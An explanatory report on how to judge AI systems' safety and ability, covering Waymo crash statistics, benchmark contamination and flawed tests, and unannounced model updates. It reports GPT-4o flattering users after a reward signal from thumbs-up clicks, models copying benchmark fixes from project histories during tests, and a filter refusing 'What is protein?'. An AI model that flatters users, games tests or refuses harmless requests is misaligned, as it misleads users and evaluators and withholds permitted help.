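*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crash that automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers have. This method doesn't measure how often either crashes, but it needs no mileage data, so it can include every operator. Jang used a language model to sort 828 reported crashes from 2021 to 2024 by type, and compared the driverless ones with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

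Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was between 0.19 and 0.56. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times another car hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. IIHS similarly found that Waymo's cars were 91% less likely per mile than human drivers to run into the back of another vehicle.

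Jang also found two ways the federal data can mislead. Operators often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, whatever the damage, so counting towed vehicles makes their crashes look more severe. Counting injuries makes them look less severe, because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside. Jang attributes about 42% of the gap in injuries per crash to this. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It also says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. The airbag point is stronger, so airbag crashes are a better measure than injuries.

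The companies' written accounts are a weaker source. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party. From the operators' accounts, the language model reached the same conclusion in only 7. Some of this gap may be the model's error, but the accounts also leave out relevant facts. In 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model classified the crash as too minor to report because the account never mentioned the airbag. Journalists who read the reports face the same difficulty. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, but it relied mainly on Waymo's reports.

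Operators do not always report crashes fully. In 2024, Waymo's rival Cruise agreed to a consent order with NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash in which its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Waymo responds that NHTSA can investigate inconsistent reports. The Cruise case supports this, but NHTSA has to notice the inconsistencies first.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims do not depend on police reports, and they reflect who was liable. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety features explain little of the gap.

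This joint study was not an independent check, because Waymo published it and several Waymo employees were among the researchers. Swiss Re has a commercial reason to estimate the risk correctly, but outsiders cannot easily obtain the claims data needed to repeat the work.

### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage provides little evidence about its death rate. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, calculated how many miles would be enough. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet has to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than the average driver.

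More precise claims require far more miles. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the fleet is as deadly as human drivers. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before release. Waymo drove about 92 million miles in four cities in the first half of 2026, a pace that would reach 275 million in 18 months, but it drives those miles in a service already open to the public.

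Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to 275 million, but it includes fatal crashes. Reyes Law, a law firm, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars up to August 2026, and says the records do not establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths. The first was a collision of several vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, hit the back of an empty Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing (2025) reported that a second vehicle then struck the rider and drove off. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes the third crash, which happened in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover.

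The human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair test has to include these crashes too. With two deaths, the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.3, and the distance needed rises from 275 million miles to about 580 million.

However, the national death rate is a poor comparison for city taxis, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. The IIHS figures for ordinary streets in four urban areas are a closer match. Human drivers there were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, while Waymo was in two. Formulas based on the bell curve are inaccurate for such low counts, as *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) warns, but the exact probability is easy to calculate. A fleet with the human rate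 would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6% of the time.

Waymo's record therefore falls just short of the usual 95% standard. The comparison is also rough, because the human figure includes many faster roads, where crashes are more likely to kill. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to report on deaths separately.

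### Adding evidence from before the road

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only road miles, but a developer also has evidence from simulations, track tests and checks on the simpler backup systems that can stop the car. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to combine this evidence with road miles using conservative Bayesian inference.

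An ordinary Bayesian calculation assigns a starting probability to every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. Nobody can justify so many starting probabilities, and when failures are rare the answer depends heavily on them. The conservative method needs much less, for instance the statement "we are 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver". It then assumes the least favourable starting probabilities consistent with that statement.

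If the car has not killed anyone, the least favourable assumption is that the remaining 10% belongs to a car barely worse than a human driver, because that is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. Let θ be the starting confidence, *p* the human death rate per mile, and ε the target rate, here one hundredth of *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the target are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(*n*(*p* − ε)).

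A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the distance needed is

*n* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε).

With a starting confidence of 90%, the car needs 69 million miles without a death instead of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. With 50% it needs 273 million, and with 10% it needs 476 million. Strong evidence gathered before the car goes on the road can therefore reduce the miles needed by about 200 million, but outsiders would have to see that evidence to know whether 90% is reasonable.

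Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed. In the example above, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because the least favourable assumption is then that the 90% belongs to a nearly perfect car, which a death makes very unlikely. The method therefore gives little support to a claim about Waymo's fatal crashes, unless an assessor counts only deaths that the car caused and compares them with the rate of deaths that human drivers cause.

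A staged version of the method seems more useful for deciding how many cars to release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the assessor estimates only the chance of completing a limited future period without a failure. Limiting deployment keeps the risk low at first, and safe driving then justifies the next stage.

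### Whether old miles count for new software

These calculations assume that the car does not change, but Waymo keeps updating its software and hardware, and its headline figures combine all versions. Zhao and colleagues warn that a redesign after a fatal crash could make the earlier data obsolete. They also argue that the earlier data can still serve as a first approximation if simple backup systems provide most of the protection and rarely change, because the overall failure rate may then stay roughly constant while the driving software evolves.

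Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that dividing the data by version would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. It says it tests every new release against set criteria before using it on the road. Scanlon and colleagues concede that an all-time figure becomes less relevant to the current system as miles accumulate. They suggest also reporting a rolling window of recent driving.

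Outsiders can already construct such a window by subtracting Waymo's December 2025 figures from those for June 2026. The older figures imply about 119 injury crashes in 170.7 million miles, and the newer ones imply about 64 more in the next 100 million. The injury crash rate fell from about 0.70 to 0.64 per million miles, while the airbag crash rate rose from about 0.28 to 0.33. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the newer figures include Atlanta for the first time. Waymo's newer software is therefore probably about as safe as the old, at least for common crashes.

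A new version's own miles could also be enough to show that it is safer than human drivers. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison, so a version would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. If the whole fleet used that version, this would take about a month. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take at least 136 million miles, or about nine months, and Waymo may have replaced the software by then. Miles driven by earlier versions therefore matter most for judging the risk of deaths, but that is also where it is hardest to know whether they still apply.

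### What the comparison leaves out

The average human driver is a low standard in some respects, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues note that having a lower crash rate than the average driver does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo says it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober and attentive people drive. That is a fair defence, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend needs a different comparison. Waymo also says there are no public data for comparing its cars with taxi drivers.

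The results also apply only to the places where Waymo has driven. Critics cited by Quartz point out that its cars use only urban roads it has already mapped. Waymo's figures exclude freeways, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a record from one city is a poor guide to the risk in another. A new city has no local record yet, so Waymo's first passengers there have to rely on its safety case, the company's own argument that a release is safe enough.

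The method does not adjust for time of day, although people crash more often per mile late at night. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more at night, adjusting for time of day would increase their advantage.

An overall crash rate also cannot show whether the car drove well in a particular case. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. According to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026), the child had minor injuries, and the company said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 before the impact. This adds one crash to a total of about 183 with injuries, but that total doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school. NHTSA opened an investigation within days, according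 to its notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

The injury figures also leave out other events, such as collisions with pets. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* mentions a neighbourhood cat that a Waymo killed in the San Francisco Bay Area and a small dog that another Waymo struck a week later. Waymo also excludes crashes that its car may have contributed to without being touched, for example by braking so suddenly that other drivers swerve into each other. It does this because police data exclude such vehicles too. The reports of these crashes remain in the federal database.

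Crash counts omit incidents in which a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus or blocks a fire engine, unless there is a collision. When asked about cars that stop unexpectedly in the road, Waymo says its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but those figures don't measure delays to ambulances. Fire department and school district records are more likely than Waymo's crash data to reveal such incidents, but comparing Waymo with human drivers would also require counting how often humans do the same.

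## Benchmark scores of language models: tests when the training data is undisclosed

Waymo's crash rate is based on millions of miles of real driving, but a newly released language model has no record of use, so buyers look at its benchmark scores. A score is usually the share of tasks the model got right. If the tasks are public, anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

Vendors train language models on large amounts of text and code from the internet, which may include public test questions and their answers. This contamination inflates scores, because a model can reproduce an answer from its training data without being able to work it out. Outsiders rarely know how much contamination there is, since most vendors don't publish their training data.

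### What memorised answers do to a score

If a model has memorised a fifth of a benchmark's items and can solve 60% of the rest, then out of 100 items it passes 20 from memory and 48 of the other 80, a score of 68%. A user's own tasks were not in the training data, so the user should expect a success rate of about 60%. A rival model that memorised nothing and solves 65% of the items would rank lower but be the better purchase.

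In general, if *m* is the share of items memorised and *r* the success rate on the others, the score is

*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*.

A reader cannot work out a model's true success rate from its benchmark score alone. A score of 68% could mean a true success rate of 68% with no items memorised, 47% with two fifths memorised, or 20% with three fifths memorised.

Memorising a fifth of a benchmark's items adds 8 points to the score of a model that solves 60% of unseen tasks, but only 2 points if the model solves 90%. In both cases the published failure rate is a fifth too low, because 1 − *s* = (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*), where *s* is the published score, *m* is the share of items memorised and *r* is the share of unseen tasks solved. Contamination therefore matters even for a strong model if a user wants to leave an agent unsupervised, since that decision depends on the failure rate.

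### How SWE-bench Verified scores a repair

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software repairs, and for about 18 months it was the standard test of coding ability at model launches. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers later fixed.

The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and edits the code. The grading software then runs two groups of tests. The first group failed on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

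Outside evaluators can run this test themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one research organisation's method. Epoch cuts off the model's internet access and deletes everything in the project's history after the date of the issue, because either could lead the model to the developers' own fix. It also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers. Vendors have left out tasks too. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500. These omissions probably have little effect on scores, but the software around the model has more. When Epoch upgraded its tools and raised its limits on the length of each attempt in February 2026, scores rose significantly. A score therefore applies to a model with a particular set-up, and a user with different tools may get different results.

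### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and remove the faulty ones. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other vendors to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

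OpenAI had at least six engineers check for faulty tests in each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One task was to make a diagramming tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of data it handles. The hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

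OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. If no model could pass the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 struggled with, it would have found tests that were too strict and mostly missed tests that were too lenient.

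GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new option called `edit_only` in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, but the task description did not mention it. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, GPT-5.2 noted that Django had added such an option around version 4.1. That information is in Django's public release notes, and a programmer who knows Django well might know it too. But this knowledge gives the model no advantage on a company's private code, which has no public release notes.

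The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, so contamination on this scale could account for the entire rise.

OpenAI then checked whether its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview could reproduce the solutions from memory. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the developers' fix and the tests, and had GPT-5 question the three models for up to 15 turns to draw out details they should not have known. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

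All three models reproduced fixes or word-for-word details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code exactly. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including its line numbers, when given little more than the task's ID. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks that had been in their training data.

This is convincing evidence that all three vendors' training data contained some of the answers. It doesn't show how many, because OpenAI published examples without a count. The *m* in the formula is still unknown for every model, so nobody can correct the old scores.

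### The replacement

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in place of the old one. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's designers tried to prevent contamination by taking the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected vendors to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. They also bought or borrowed private code from start-ups for a separate set of tasks.

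The licences seem to have helped. When OpenAI ran its memory check on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249.

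If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score only 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes, but the engineers listed this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. On the other broken tasks, models may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code or found the answer somewhere.

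The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. These models could look up the answers during the test and hadn't memorised them. Epoch prevents such lookups by deleting the later history.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published ranking include an audit trail with audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would help buyers most. If a model scored 80% on all tasks and 65% on the cleaner subset, buyers would see the problem without auditing anything themselves.

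### Looking for contamination from outside

Outsiders can compare a model's scores on old items and on items written after its training cut-off, the date of the most recent data used to train it. If the two sets are equally difficult, they can use the gap to estimate *m*, the share of old items the model answers from memory. For a model that scores 68% on old items and 60% on new ones, *m* = (0.68 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.2.

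This estimate is imprecise because there are usually few new items. With 50 of them, a measured score of 60% could plausibly reflect a true score between 46% and 74%, so *m* could be anything from zero to about two fifths. The new items may also be harder than the old ones for reasons unrelated to memory. The vendor supplies the cut-off date and may have added later data in a final stage of training. Once the new items are public, they can end up in the next model's training data.

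Evaluators can also rewrite the items, for example by changing the names and numbers in a maths problem. If a model solves the original and fails the rewritten version, it may have memorised the original. But language models are sensitive to small changes in wording even on questions they have never seen, so a lower score on the rewritten items doesn't prove contamination. A similar score doesn't rule it out either, because a model trained on the worked solution may be able to apply it to the new numbers. Rewriting a software repair task also takes a lot of work, since the evaluator has to change the project's code and tests as well as the description.

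The memory check that OpenAI used gives the strongest evidence when the model recites a developer's comment word for word, because it is very unlikely to do so by chance. A failed check shows little, because vendors can train models to refuse requests to recite text, the evaluator may not find the right prompt, and a model can benefit from a detail such as `edit_only` without being able to recite the fix.

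A vendor can check whether its model was trained on the test items much better than outsiders can, because it can search the training data for them. The search would miss paraphrases but would count the exact matches.

Users who have private records can avoid most of the problem by testing the model on them. A company could take 40 bug fixes that its own programmers made recently, restore the code to its state before each fix, and count how many the model completes. The result would be uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points either way, but it would not depend on the vendor's account of its training data. The company should first check whether the vendor is allowed to train on what customers send, because if it is, the test may be usable only once.

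### What vendors disclose about training data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scores 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. One question is whether the company measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the tests it reports. None of the 13 does so adequately.

The companies also disclosed little about the training data itself. They averaged 15% on five questions about its size, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can examine or replicate it. Eight companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. IBM answered all five, so full disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

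*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) reports that companies' average score over all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This overstates the decline in transparency because the researchers changed the questions and raised the standard for several of them. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

Governments have begun to require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires vendors of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, following a template from the European Commission. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025 and applies to older models from August 2027. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their datasets, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted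 or personal material.

Neither law requires vendors to report contamination. A training data summary might confirm that a vendor trained on public code, but it would not show whether a particular repair was in the data. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for copyright holders and the public, not for buyers interpreting test scores.

Vendors object that their choice and mixture of data are trade secrets. The EU's law says the summary should take trade secrets into account, which is one reason the summary can be so general. The AI company xAI sued to block California's law on similar grounds. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits also discourage vendors from describing their data, since a detailed list could help the people suing them. Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit.

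Both objections carry some weight against publishing the data, but very little against publishing an overlap figure. A vendor could state that it found 90 of a benchmark's 500 items in its training data without revealing anything else about that data. An outside evaluator could check the figure under a confidentiality agreement. More likely, vendors don't publish overlap figures because each would lower its own score while its rivals kept theirs.

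### Passing the tests and doing the job

Even if a benchmark's problems were not in the training data, a model's score may not measure what the user needs. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether repairs that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests are good enough to use. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs in three of the benchmark's projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

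The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had originally accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average, and METR concluded that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

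Some of the rejected repairs worked but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem, even though they passed every test. Reviewers can clean up untidy repairs, but a team that lets an agent change its code unsupervised would ship the broken ones too.

METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after getting comments. It also says that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models may do better.

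METR's results also complicate OpenAI's finding that the tests reject good repairs. METR's maintainers reviewed repairs that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found an acceptable repair for only one task. The two findings could both be right, because OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests should be most common, and a repair can work but still be too poor to accept. Twenty-seven tasks are also too few to settle the question.

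Similar gaps are common in other benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. The review assessed construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the papers offered evidence of validity. For example, students take the AIME, an American maths competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score therefore doesn't predict how it will handle awkward numbers.

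Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, though both are easy to calculate. For example, a score of 80.9% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way, so a lead of one or two points over a rival may be due to chance.

Buyers can also compare a model's scores across benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several tests of mathematical reasoning should produce similar results if they measure the same ability. A model that leads on one maths test but is mediocre on three others probably has an advantage specific to that test. Agreement between the tests is weaker evidence, because a model could have trained on the answers to all four.

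### Public rankings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, tests models on visitors' own requests instead of fixed questions. Each visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. Memorised answers are much less of a problem because visitors keep writing new requests, but the votes measure which answers visitors prefer, not whether the answers are correct.

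The differences at the top are also small. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and OpenAI's had 1,481. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a 22-point gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53 times in 100.

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had reached second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one it released for download. When the site added the released version, it placed 32nd. Anyone who had chosen the downloadable model because of its ranking had relied on a test of a different version. The site's operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they understood it, and they tightened their rules.

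*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published later that month, found that a few vendors could test many private versions on the site and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's voting data. The study estimated that even limited extra data could improve a model's results on Arena-style questions by up to 112%.

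Choosing the best of many versions inflates a rating even if the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a rating with a typical random error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, nearly the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026.

The site's operators replied that the study contained errors, that any vendor could submit as many versions as it wanted, and that publishing ratings for models the public could not use was pointless. Fresh votes after release would also remove the random error in the example, but not an advantage that a vendor gained by learning which style of answer voters like. Readers of the ranking still cannot see how many versions each vendor tried.

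### Right once or right every time

Benchmarks usually give a model credit for one correct answer, but a user who delegates a task repeatedly needs the model to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the difference. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

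The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter score, which gave credit only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five answered every group correctly at least once in four tries, so they could solve the questions but did not do so reliably. Across all 18 models, the share of groups answered correctly at least once exceeded the share answered consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

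A user cannot tell from a single-try score whether a model fails the same questions every time or fails at random. For example, two models could both score 97%, where the first always fails the same 3 questions in 100 and the second has a 3% chance of failing any question. If each question is asked four times, the first model gets 97% of them right all four times, but the second only about 89%. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first model. The second may fail on any task, and if a job takes 20 steps that all have to go right, it will finish only about 54% of the time.

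The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. This made the set harder for models, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how consistent they are on everyday requests. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Results should therefore be better for people who use a model only for text.

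Google has published about 20% of the questions and withheld the rest, which protects them from contamination. But outsiders cannot check most of the test, and Google's own models are among those ranked.

Users can measure consistency on their own tasks by running each task several times with small changes in wording and counting it as a success only if every run is correct. Running 30 tasks four times each shows how consistent the model is on those tasks, but the 120 runs may count as only 30 trials under the rule of three.

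## Updates to ChatGPT and Claude: systems that change after users test them

A user who runs 30 tasks four times each gets some evidence about the model that answered them. If the vendor changes the product the next day, those results may no longer apply, even though the name and price are the same. Waymo's software updates raise the same doubt about miles driven on earlier versions, but a chatbot vendor can change its product for millions of people within a day without having to tell anyone.

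A vendor can change several parts of an AI system without changing its name. Further training can alter the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The vendor can rewrite the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed ahead of each user's request, at any time. It can also change the safety filters, which check requests and may block them or pass them to a weaker model. It can move the model to other chips, alter the software that runs it, or change default settings such as how long the model reasons before answering.

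Some changes happen within days. In the week Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" triggered a safety filter that moved the user to a less capable model. By the time Understanding AI published *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the same question got a normal answer.

### GPT-4o learns to flatter

GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT from May 2024. Over the following year OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness without changing its name. The update of 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how OpenAI came to release this update.

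OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting it to favor answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

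The new version did well in automated tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured flattery, and asking users whether they liked the answers was bound to miss it because people tend to like being flattered. Some of the employees who try out each new model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback instead and released it.

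The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that users soon complained about the model's tone. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI had decided the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. People had used the flattering version for four or five days.

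OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. It published a first explanation within days and the full account on 2 May. It promised to announce even subtle updates, to test for flattery before each launch, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the figures look good. Users can check whether OpenAI announces its updates, but not whether a tester's doubts would now stop a launch.

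### Claude gets worse without a new model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes Claude's problems in August and September 2025 to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long documents | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, in place everywhere by 18 September |
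| A wrong setting on some servers produced stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| A software bug sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The bug that dropped words shows how hard such faults are to foresee. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), then picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the likeliest tokens, and for some combinations of model and workload it returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until August 2025, when Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one request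 and fail on the next.

The misrouted requests were hard to notice because they were rare at first and affected users unevenly. They initially made up only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so one customer could get poor answers for a whole session while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

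Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected customers but slowed the investigation.

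Anthropic disclosed the problem in stages. On 9 September, its status page described the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage" (Willison, 2025). On 12 September, Anthropic reported in *Model output quality* (2025), its running log of the incident, that it had found the causes. It published the 16% figure in its full account on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by making Claude worse at busy times. The company denied ever doing this, and the faults it described explain the complaints well, but customers had to take its word for it.

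### What happened in 2026

Claude Code users went through something similar the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a feature meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after an hour away. Because of a bug, the program cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
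- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Coding got worse, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The program displayed a notice explaining the lower effort setting, but most users kept the default. The other two changes were much harder to spot. The bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic kept its engineers from reproducing it. The word limit passed weeks of testing before Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the system prompt at a time, and one of them showed a 3% drop. As in 2025, users made it possible to find the faults by sending in specific examples.

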